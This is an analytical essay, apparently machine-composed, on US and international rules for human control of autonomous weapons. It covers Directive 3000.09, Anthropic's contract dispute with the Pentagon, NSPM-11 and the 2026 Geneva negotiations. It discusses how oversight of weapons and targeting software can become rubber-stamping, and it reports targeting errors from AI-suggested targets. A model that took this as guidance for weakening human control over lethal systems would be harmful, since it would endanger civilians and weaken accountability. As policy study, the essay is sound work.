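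Pentagon officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes one saying that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and reports the official's claim that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. That claim can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes Phalanx and Patriot, which can do both. The promise of a human in the loop also describes current practice, and the department decides which decisions are critical.

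The same report describes a new edition of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The doctrine predicts a move from "human in the loop" systems to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them.

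### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

A new autonomous weapon needs approval twice unless it is exempt. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it before formal development. For the second review, before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

In practice, the three officials decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate". At the first review, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they require results from realistic tests, trained operators, and a way to monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail.

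The 2023 version exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
2. supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
3. supervised weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles on operations;
4. weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

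The third exemption was new in 2023. The second and third exemptions let the weapon select only "materiel" (equipment), whereas the 2012 version ruled out "selecting humans as targets". Neither wording protects people inside the equipment, such as the pilot of a fighter aircraft.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's standards on testing, training and human judgment. But the second exemption covers weapons like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Problems with Patriot's system for recognizing friendly aircraft had shown up in many exercises before the war. Reviewers who asked for test results might well have noticed them, even if senior officials in Washington would not have spotted a fault in the software.

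The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons. A waiver removes the check that a weapon meets the "appropriate levels" standard, but the weapon must still meet it.

It is unclear how often the senior review has been used. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons.

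Human Rights Watch called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of such weapons, but accepted that it showed the department was serious about having a process. Breaking Defense found that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews but no major new limits. It also reported the Pentagon's statement at the release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Supporters and critics largely agree on what the directive does, but disagree about whether a review is enough when its results are secret and the reviewers may approve anything lawful.

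### The directive beside Strategic Computing and the 1987 law

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, section 224 of the 1987 defence act and Directive 3000.09 differ greatly on who must decide and when.

| Question | Strategic Computing (from 1983) | Section 224 (1987) | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Research on a land vehicle, a pilot's assistant and battle management | Missile defences that fire in the boost or post-boost phase | Most weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, but not mines or cyber weapons |
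| Who must decide? | No general rule; in practice, pilots and naval staffs kept their authority | A person at "an appropriate level of authority" | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgment; three officials approve some designs |
| When? | No rule | Before the defence opens fire, though how long before is unclear | No rule for the shot; reviews come before development and before service |
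| Does it bind? | No | Yes, as a law on federal agencies | Yes, as an order within the department |
| Who can waive or change it? | DARPA | Congress | The deputy secretary can waive the review; the department can rewrite the directive |

The law and the directive both use the word "appropriate", but they apply it to different things. The law requires that a person with appropriate authority make a decision, while the directive only requires designers to make an appropriate amount of human judgment possible.

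Section 224 forbids an agency to support a defence satellite programmed to open fire when it detects a fourth missile launch. Under the directive alone, the three officials could approve such a design. They would probably have to review it, because the second exemption is for "local defense", a poor description of shooting at a missile over another continent. The directive also applies in full to a robot tank, which section 224 does not cover.

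Strategic Computing is hard to compare with Directive 3000.09 because "autonomous" has a different sense in each. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) was autonomous in that it was meant to plan a route and drive it by itself. The directive's definition depends entirely on selecting and engaging targets. The ALV was unarmed, and the directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. Only the "smart weapons" that DARPA added in 1986 clearly fit the later meaning, so the shared word does not show that the Pentagon was planning in 1983 for what it regulated in 2012.

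### An armed land vehicle under the directive

Suppose that DARPA had finished the ALV and the Army had put missiles on it to make the anti-tank robot its Infantry School wanted. Whether it would need senior review depends on how the Army meant to use it:

| Use | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier finds the target, aims and fires by remote control | No review | No review |
| The vehicle drives itself and finds tanks; a soldier selects which to attack | No review | No review |
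| The vehicle finds and attacks any enemy tank in an area | Review | Review |
| The vehicle shoots down missiles aimed at it while an operator watches | Review | No review |

The last row differs because the 2012 exemption for self-defence covered only bases and vehicles with people in them. By 2023 the armed forces had more robotic vehicles to protect. An anti-missile gun defending such a vehicle may endanger people even though its target is a missile, because soldiers often walk beside these vehicles and the gun may hit whatever is behind the missile.

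The jammed radio that worried Leighty and Lane matters most in the second row. Under the 2012 version, an uncrewed vehicle that lost contact could not attack targets that no authorized person had selected. The 2023 version omits this prohibition. However, a vehicle designed to start choosing its own targets when the radio failed would have an autonomous mode, so it would lose the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and need a review.

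The real ALV could not have passed that review. Its software could not reliably find the edges of a road, so its makers could not have shown that it would tell a tank from a tractor under realistic conditions. In the 1980s, such failures kept robots unarmed without any rule against arming them. Under the directive, they would be grounds for refusing approval, but a vehicle without them could be approved to fight on its own.

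### A cockpit assistant with prearranged actions

The Pilot's Associate mostly gave advice, but in its 1988 demonstration it also released flares. A later version might have carried out other actions the pilot had arranged beforehand.

- **Jamming a radar that locks on to the aircraft.** This needs no senior review, because jamming is non-lethal and directed at equipment. Releasing flares is even less of a problem, since a decoy arguably applies no force to anything.
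- **Firing at each of four enemy fighters as it comes within range, after the pilot has picked out that formation.** The pilot has selected a specific target group and the software controls only the timing. The system is semi-autonomous and exempt.
- **Shooting down a missile about to hit the aircraft, unless the pilot cancels.** This is a supervised defence of a crewed aircraft against a fast attack, so it too is exempt.
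- **Attacking any aircraft that the software identifies as hostile during the flight.** The pilot has preauthorized a class of targets. The assistant would be autonomous and would need both reviews, unless the designers confined it to aircraft already attacking.

A single system could offer all four actions. The last would then bring the whole system under review, because the directive applies to weapons that have both kinds of mode.

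Under the directive, an assistant that only ranked targets would need no senior review, however strongly its ranking influenced the pilot. In the 1980s, Joseph Weizenbaum worried that a commander would press whichever button the computer suggested. The directive addresses that worry through training and clear displays, but not through senior review.

The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that works apart from any weapon, as Maven does when it sorts drone footage. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update, though he agrees that people cannot settle on what "autonomous weapons" means. The broader definition would extend the directive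 to the steps where many errors begin, but it would also cover more software than three senior officials could review.

### The dispute over contract terms

In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to the Associated Press report *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

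President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies that a foreign enemy might use to sabotage national security systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge temporarily blocked both measures, according to Hoodline (2026), which credits CBS News. By 1 October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

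Meanwhile, Claude was part of Maven, and ARI cites reports that the military used it there in the war with Iran. This did not necessarily breach the limits Anthropic wanted, because Maven suggests targets and people decide whether to attack them. ARI adds that the same operations produced targeting errors and it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to check the software's suggestions. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have addressed that problem.

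No general US statute prohibits fully autonomous weapons, and the directive permits them after review, so "any lawful use" would include them. Anthropic was therefore asking for a restriction that US law did not contain.

The government's best argument is that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier should not be able to withdraw a tool in the middle of a war. But the department can rewrite its own directive, whereas a contract would have bound it for as long as the agreement lasted. Even so, the contract would have given limited protection, because it would have covered only one company's products. In May 2026 the department agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

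### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as speeding up AI adoption and revoking some Biden administration restrictions.

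Two of the memorandum's requirements are relevant to the dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or alter it significantly without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

On weapons, the memorandum requires AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it calls for systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition without anyone approving its shots. The memorandum does not repeal the older standard, so the new directive could keep it.

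Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that month to ask how the update would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from hitting American troops (Gallego, 2026). He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and feared that an enemy might manipulate systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste to cause such accidents.

The deadline was 3 September. The new version was still not public at the end of that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No news of its release had appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

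The department has not waited for it. On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a day later the Army announced plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. Forty years after the Infantry School's request, the Army is again planning for robots that fight, now as part of a department-wide project. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the command two months after Hegseth's order.

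KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey, published in October by Congress's auditors, the GAO, that gives some idea of how well the department follows its softer rules. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

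Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, but the 2023 directive relies on similar principles for weapons that use AI. A shortage of people who understand them therefore weakens the directive too.

### Proposals for a legal minimum

Congress could set a minimum level of human involvement that the department could not change. According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 mostly called for frameworks and a steering committee for AI in general. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further. Its draft of the next year's act would write both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the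 text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

The draft also adds some of the detail the standard lacks. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, switch to manual control if something failed, and keep records of how they selected targets. The department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. A separate clause would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow the military down.

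A strict reading of these provisions would make a human on the loop the legal minimum. A Harpy-type drone that hunts alone after losing contact could not meet them, because nobody could intervene. But commanders most want such a weapon when contact is lost, so the department would probably argue that choosing the area and a time limit before launch is enough supervision. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. As of October, the Senate's draft had not become law.

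ARI instead wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for defences that must react faster. A fixed time is easier to enforce than "appropriate" judgment. But if the weapon fires unless somebody objects within five seconds, the law would require only a human on the loop, which ARI itself expects to become rubber-stamping. An operator who took only five seconds per target could also approve 720 targets an hour.

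The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes could have read the airliner's altitude in five seconds, but he did not look at it in the several minutes he had. Five more seconds before giving the order would not have helped the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready", because he did not know he had a decision to make.

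## 2013 to 2026: "Meaningful human control" in international negotiations

"Meaningful human control" is the standard that campaigners and many governments want a treaty to set for autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The group meant more by "meaningful" than a person pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it, which Joseph Weizenbaum had feared in the 1980s. Governments have since agreed that human control and judgment matter, but not on how much of either a weapon needs. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop rules, which may not be binding.

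### From a campaign phrase to a draft

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

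In 2019 the parties adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. The principles affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Others cover legal reviews of new weapons and the risk that terrorists acquire them. None mentions meaningful human control. The closest concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Under wording this broad, the work of the engineers who wrote Patriot's firing rules years before any war would arguably satisfy the principle.

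Many states wanted firmer rules and came to favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Two tiers make agreement easier, because a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would also ban the Phalanx guns that protect warships.

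The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has backed the effort since 2023. In the First Committee's vote that year, 164 states were in favour, 5 were against and 8 abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. India and Russia voted against and China abstained. That resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution, welcomed by Stop Killer Robots (2025), that called for work on a text "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Support had hardly changed since 2023, although the request had become much more demanding. But these resolutions are not binding, and the consensus rule in Geneva gave the few opponents more influence there.

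### What the draft required

From 2024 the expert group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still met this definition if the target's characteristics had been set beforehand, so preauthorization did not count as intervention.

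The draft banned the use of any such weapon that nobody could use lawfully, or whose effects its users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. For all others, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to ensure this by several measures:

- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
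- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during the operation;
- making sure that someone could deactivate it in time "and/or" that it would destroy or disable itself;
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

A Harpy-type drone could meet most of these measures. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of radar to attack, its fuel limits how long it can search, and a self-destruct mechanism would satisfy the fourth measure even if nobody could call the drone back. The draft therefore allowed some weapons with the human out of the loop, provided that people had set narrow enough limits before launch. It also worded the measures as things that states "should" do, whereas it stated its prohibitions outright.

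### What it lost in September 2026

The expert group had to finish by 4 September 2026. In the last week, the chair removed a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making or acquiring weapons that they could not use lawfully. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that he feared "should" would weaken obligations states already had. He therefore left the matter for later negotiations.

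Larger cuts came on the final day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. They removed the requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that states consider ethics. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the text lost its references to explainability, traceability, design and development.

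IANS also reports the removal of a clause requiring people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. If the clause meant every target, it would have required a human in the loop, and a weapon that complied would no longer have fitted the group's definition of an autonomous weapon. The December draft contained nothing so strict. It called only for a person to assess the legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects" of the weapon's targeting functions, and the deleted clause may have been closer to this weaker requirement.

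Another change, in word order, may matter more. The December draft spoke of "human judgement and control". On the last evening of the September session, shortly before the group adopted the report, a Turkish delegate referred to "control and human judgment". American and Brazilian delegates used the same phrase the following week, according to two United Nations transcripts made by speech-recognition software. If that is the adopted wording, "human" describes only the judgment, and a state could argue that software may exercise the control. That would suit the United States, which in March had refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Human Rights Watch reads the text as requiring both human control and human judgment, so each side can claim that the wording supports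 its position.

The chair put two explanations of the definition on record before the group adopted it. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A Patriot battery with an automatic mode would therefore count as autonomous even if its crew never used that mode. Section 224, the American missile-defence law of 1987, similarly covers any design that "would permit" automatic fire.

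Second, he distinguished between a class of targets, from which the weapon itself chooses, and a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's parties held their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026, finishing after 4 a.m. the next day. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments and reports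 that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether to make it a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate is an advance on the previous one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But the parties still decide by consensus, so the governments that cut the text in September can do so again.

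Statements at a September preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, show that the parties disagree widely. The table combines these statements with other reports of the parties' positions.

| | On human control | On a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Resisted "human control" as a fixed standard, but welcomed the September wording | Opposes binding rules; wants more work on how existing law applies |
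| Russia | Considers it important, but would let each state choose its form | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions |
| China | Supports it in general terms | Supports developing rules within the convention, by consensus |
| India | Calls the September text a balanced foundation | Wants further deliberation, and no stigma on new technology |
| Red Cross | Wants effects that users can predict and limit, and no weapons that target people | Wants a binding one now |
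| Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and others | Want stronger guarantees than the September text | Want negotiations to begin |

China's position is the least clear. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes a rhetorical commitment to human control that is open to interpretation. Other governments may also promise human control but oppose a demand for it. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain and France voted against, three years after issuing a joint statement on keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, such as its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons.

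Singapore made the best practical case for patience when its delegate argued in September that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective. Austria replied, in effect, that more discussion without a goal would not settle anything either. States that want a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as they did over anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. That precedent supports both sides, because it quickly produced a clear rule, but the largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, never joined the ban and are not bound by it.

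### What control is supposed to consist of

Campaigners, the Red Cross and sympathetic states describe meaningful control in different ways, but five requirements recur.

**Information.** The person using the weapon has to understand what it will do and what is around it. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users probably will not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. The December draft addressed this with realistic tests, training and understandable displays. In September the chair softened one of the relevant paragraphs so that states would only have to ensure that a system *can* be understood. He said it is difficult to ensure that people do understand it. The weaker requirement is easier still to meet without the words "predictable" and "explainable".

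Neither the December draft nor the accounts of the September text mention a minimum time for a decision, though the draft did include a call for states to reduce automation bias. Turkey put on record that the text should not "be read as requiring constant direct human control". Most states would probably accept that, since no crew can supervise every second of a torpedo's run. But under that reading, users may make all their judgements before launch, when they know least about what the weapon will encounter.

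The "and/or" weakened the requirement that someone have the power to stop the attack. A person who can cancel an attack may act on new information, such as the presence of a hospital beside the target, while a self-destruct timer only limits how long a mistake can last.

**Limits on target, area and duration.** States agree on these more readily than on the others because armies already use such limits, but they disagree about which targets to rule out. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions. The first would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning might be full of civilians by the time a weapon found it, whereas a tank remains a military object. The second would have banned weapons "triggered by the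 presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to that of the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC argued that weapons targeting people would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that police forces and criminals might also acquire them.

These additions would have closed large gaps, but a rule about permitted targets does not help when a weapon misidentifies what it detects, as Patriot did in 2003.

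Every government in the talks accepts that people, not machines, are responsible for an attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) argued that real accountability is possible only with meaningful control. A commander who could not have foreseen what a weapon would do, and could not have stopped it, would be hard to convict, because criminal courts usually look for intent or knowledge. In 1985 Phil Lemmons proposed holding whoever deployed the weapon responsible for everything it did. That would ensure someone was accountable, but it would also punish some people for accidents, and few armed forces would agree to it.

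The United States objects that the law of armed conflict does not require a fixed list and that such a list could restrict useful weapons. This objection is sound for a gun that has five seconds to stop a missile. But it does not explain the removal of "predictable" and "reliable", since a navy needs its guns to be both. The United States may have worried more about the legal effect of the words. The chair reported that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the draft as agreed under the law of armed conflict.

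### A carrier commander's adviser

DARPA's battle management system for an aircraft carrier makes a good test of these requirements, because it gave the commander exactly the role that officials liked to describe: the computer would compare responses and the commander would choose. On paper this is a human in the loop, and it compares with the five requirements as follows:

| Requirement | What the role provided | What it did not address |
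|---|---|---|
| Information | A picture of the threats and a ranking of the options | An independent source for checking either |
| Time to judge | Faster staff work | Any minimum time for the commander |
| Power to stop the attack | The freedom to reject every option | How to halt an attack once under way, which depended on ordinary naval orders |
| Limits | None of its own | Which targets, areas and durations the options could include |
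| An accountable person | The commander, who made the choice | The responsibility of those who wrote the rules and supplied the data |

The commander's role fully meets at most one requirement, the last, and he would have been accountable even without the computer. He can reject the options, but that freedom is worth less if he cannot tell why the computer recommends one of them.

Suppose a radar contact is approaching the carrier and the program compares two responses. It scores each out of 100 for protecting the ships, which counts for 70% of the total, and for damaging the enemy, which counts for 30%. The scores in this example are invented.

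- Attack now: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84
- Send a fighter to identify it first: 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 = 77.5

The program recommends attacking. Now suppose its designers had added a third criterion, the safety of civilians, and weighted the three at 50%, 20% and 30%. If attacking scores 40 for civilian safety and identifying first scores 95, the totals become:

- Attack now: 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 71
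- Identify it first: 0.5 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 95 = 83

The order reverses, although the contact is the same. The commander makes the final choice in both cases, but unless he knows the weights, he cannot tell that someone has already decided how much civilian lives count. Under a standard that required adequate information, he would have to know the weights.

The Geneva text would not require it, because the carrier system could not engage a target and so falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, however much its ranking influenced the person who could. The same is true of the software that now suggests targets to American analysts. A treaty based on the September text could therefore ban an uncontrollable drone without covering the arrangement that Weizenbaum worried about. The Lieber Institute, summarizing an article on such software, writes that a human approval records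 authorization but does not by itself establish that the commander understood the recommendation.

Recent wars have not settled how much control such approvals provide. IANS cites an earlier Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One person checking 1,000 targets without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, while twenty people sharing the work would have had almost half an hour. It is therefore hard to judge the checks from the total without knowing how many people reviewed the targets, what other evidence they consulted and how many suggestions they rejected. Anews notes that public information often does not establish how involved people were in individual attacks, and this applies to the drones in Ukraine as much as to targeting software.

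### Old arguments and new ones

American critics in the 1980s mostly asked whether the machines would work, while negotiators in Geneva also ask whether a machine that works could obey the law of armed conflict. The law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Better sensors help distinguish soldiers from civilians, but weighing harm against advantage is harder to automate because the value of destroying a tank depends on the battle around it. Destroying a tank that blocks the only bridge may justify a risk to civilians that destroying the same tank in a repair yard would not. Russia argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. This may be true of precise weapons aimed at clear military targets, but it is no reason to leave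 other autonomous weapons unregulated.

The argument from dignity is also largely new. It holds that a person should not die because a machine matched them to a target profile, even if the machine never makes a mistake. In the 2023 committee debate, Egypt's representative objected to leaving an algorithm in full control of decisions to kill. Unlike the case Ornstein and his colleagues made, this argument would still apply however much the technology improved. Its weakness is that artillery shells and naval mines also kill people nobody has thought about, so its supporters have to explain why being selected by software is worse than being hit at random. One answer is that a targeting profile treats a kind of person as a target wherever they appear. That supports the Red Cross's proposed ban, but not restrictions on weapons aimed at missiles.

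Machine learning changed the technical argument. An officer who doubted an expert system's advice could ask for the rules behind it. A program trained on thousands of images of tanks has no such rules, only a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. It may recognize a tank that no programmer described, which the software of the 1980s could not do, but it may also rely on something irrelevant, such as the mud around most of the tanks in its examples. For this reason, many states wanted the words "explainable" and "traceable", and the December draft would have barred weapons from significantly changing their mission by learning in the field.

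The debate has added little about speed to what the critics and DARPA's planners were saying forty years ago, but it has advanced on testing. David Parnas argued that nobody could see a missile defence perform in a real war before depending on it. His objection is weaker for drones, because armies use them every day and can learn from their failures. But those lessons apply to the software version that was used, and a new version may behave differently. The December draft asked states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon chose its targets. In September, France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems as an open question.
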